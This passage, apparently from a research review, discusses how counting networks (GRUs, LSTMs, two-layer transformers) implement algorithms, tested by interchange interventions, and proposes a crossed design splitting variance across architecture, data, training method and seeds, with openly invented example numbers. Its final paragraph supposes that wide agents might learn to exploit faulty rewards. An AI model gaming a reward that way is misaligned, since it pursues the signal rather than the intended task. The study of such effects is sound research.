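Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a clearer difference between architectures. Their networks saw between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and then a trigger token, and had to produce the same number of response tokens followed by an end marker. They trained five seeds per condition and analysed networks that were over 99 per cent accurate.

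At least three algorithms solve this task. Up-Down keeps one count, which rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response, and ends the output when the count reaches 0. Up-Up counts demonstration tokens and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. A third algorithm stores no count and instead rescans the whole sequence at every step, adding 1 for each demonstration token and subtracting 1 for each response. After five demonstration tokens and two responses, Up-Down holds 3, Up-Up holds 5 and 2, and the third algorithm recomputes 5 − 2 from the sequence.

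To test for these counts, the researchers trained a rotation $Q$ that gathers the count into a few entries of the hidden state. If $h$ is the state in one run, $h_s$ the state in another, and $D$ a matrix that selects those entries, the edited state is

$$h' = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Qh + D\,Qh_s\big)$$

Suppose the original run has 3 responses left and the other run has 7. After the edit, a network that uses Up-Down should produce 7 more responses. The edit counts as a success only if every remaining token matches the prediction. Finding units that correlate with the count wasn't enough. In one small recurrent network, two units followed the count closely, but copying their values from another run gave the predicted output only 39.9 per cent of the time.

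The recurrent networks were GRUs and a related design called LSTM. When the demonstration and response tokens were different, the Up-Down algorithm fitted these networks better than Up-Up. When the researchers used the same token for both, the goal was just as clear and the networks still solved the task, but rotations no longer matched the GRUs well to either algorithm.

A more flexible linear map raised the success rate for these GRUs above 95 per cent, but it did so for both Up-Down and Up-Up. The count in Up-Down is the difference between the two counts in Up-Up, so a linear map can convert one description into the other. Morrison and colleagues had the same difficulty with 2x+2 and 2(x+1). The flexible map fit another candidate algorithm less well, reaching only 89.4 per cent for the GRUs with a shared token and 72.2 per cent for those with different ones.

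The two-layer transformers kept no running total. To show this, Grant and colleagues replaced the entire state at the latest position, after the first layer, with one from another run. In 96.4 per cent of cases, the transformers continued as they would have without the replacement. In a recurrent network, the same replacement would change everything that follows, because later steps have no other record of the past.

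The researchers also prove that a shallow transformer can't build up a total one token at a time. Attention passes information between positions only once per layer, and each new total depends on the previous one, so updating a total 20 times takes 20 attention layers. The proof doesn't rule out a transformer that adds up all the earlier tokens at once, as in the third algorithm.

This is the best case so far for crediting architecture, because the proof applies to every seed and every set of training data. But the proof rules out only one kind of solution, and the data affected which of the remaining kinds the transformers learned. In the basic task, the number of demonstrations also determines the position of the trigger token, so a network can partly determine the count from positions. The researchers broke this link by inserting tokens that the network had to ignore. Interventions based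 on the third algorithm then succeeded in 93.5 per cent of cases, up from 80.0.

Wider GRUs matched Up-Down better, which resembles the result of Bhalla and colleagues. Grant and colleagues speculate that the directions for the count and for other information are more likely to be perpendicular in a wider state. Their rotation requires perpendicular directions, so the trend could partly reflect the measure. A narrow network might follow the same algorithm with overlapping directions, and the rotation would then make it look like a worse match.

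### Crossing architecture with data and training

To credit a result to architecture, researchers need to rule out other factors that were the same in all their runs. They can do this with a crossed design, in which they train every architecture on every dataset with every training method, using many seeds for each combination. They can then divide the variation in the results among these factors.

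Suppose we train sorting networks with one or two heads, on lists with wide or narrow gaps, using either correct answers or a reward. The table gives invented numbers for their average accuracy on lists longer than those in training.

| Heads | Gaps in the training lists | Correct answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | wide | 50% | 46% |
| One | narrow | 74% | 70% |
| Two | wide | 82% | 78% |
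| Two | narrow | 82% | 78% |

Suppose also that in each of the eight combinations, half the seeds score 15 points above the combination's average and half score 15 points below it. This is plausible, since Zhao and colleagues found separate groups of successful and unsuccessful seeds on addition and counting. A factor with two settings contributes a variance equal to the square of half the difference between the settings' average scores. Networks with two heads average 80 per cent and those with one head average 60, so the number of heads contributes a variance of 10² = 100.

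| Source of variation | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | ((80 − 60)/2)² | 100 | 25% |
| Gaps | ((76 − 64)/2)² | 36 | 9% |
| Training method | ((72 − 68)/2)² | 4 | 1% |
| Combination of heads and gaps | ((32 − 8)/4)² | 36 | 9% |
| Seed | 15² | 225 | 56% |

The table has a row for the combination of heads and gaps because a second head adds 32 points with wide gaps but only 8 with narrow ones. Researchers who tested only one kind of list could have a clear goal and still not be able to tell that the size of architecture's effect depends on the data.

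The seeds matter even more. If someone trains only one network with one head and one with two on narrow gaps, then in a quarter of such comparisons the two-headed network has an unlucky seed and the one-headed network has a lucky one, which puts the one-headed network 22 points ahead. With five seeds for each, the standard error of the difference is 9.5 points, larger than the true difference of 8. It falls to 4.7 points with 20 seeds and to 2.1 with 100.

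The shares of variance also depend on the experiment's settings. If the two kinds of list had more similar gaps, the data would account for less and architecture for more, although the networks would work the same way. A statement like "architecture explains 25 per cent" therefore makes sense only with a list of what the researchers varied and by how much.

Gatmiry and colleagues come closest to this design for sorting. They varied the seed, initialization scale, width, vocabulary, training length, layers and heads, mostly one or two at a time. Their explanation for the effect of width is a reason to test it in combination with initialization scale. They suggest that a wider network can tell numbers apart with smaller weights, so widening a network that starts with small weights makes the single-stage solution easier to reach. If so, width should matter less when the starting weights are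 larger.

A crossed design also needs a measure that means the same thing for every architecture. Accuracy on longer lists works for any network that can process them. Another option is how often an intervention on rank has the predicted effect, provided the map that locates rank is equally flexible in each network. Agreement between attention scores and the true order is unsuitable because a GRU without attention has no such scores.

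### A test with an ambiguous goal

One could test whether a clear goal makes it easier to credit architecture. Bhalla and colleagues trained their agents only with a clear reward, and none of the other experiments described so far compares clear goals with ambiguous ones. A simple test would be to train agents of several widths from many seeds, some with the usual reward and some with an unreliable one that occasionally rewards an unsorted list, and then calculate architecture's share of the variance under each.

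If unreliable rewards only add random variation, the argument holds. In the invented example, an extra variance of 100 would lower the share for heads from 25 to 20 per cent. But noise could affect some architectures more than others. If wide networks learned to exploit the faulty rewards and narrow ones ignored them, width would explain more of the behaviour under the ambiguous goal than under the clear one, and the clear goal would have hidden a real difference between the architectures.
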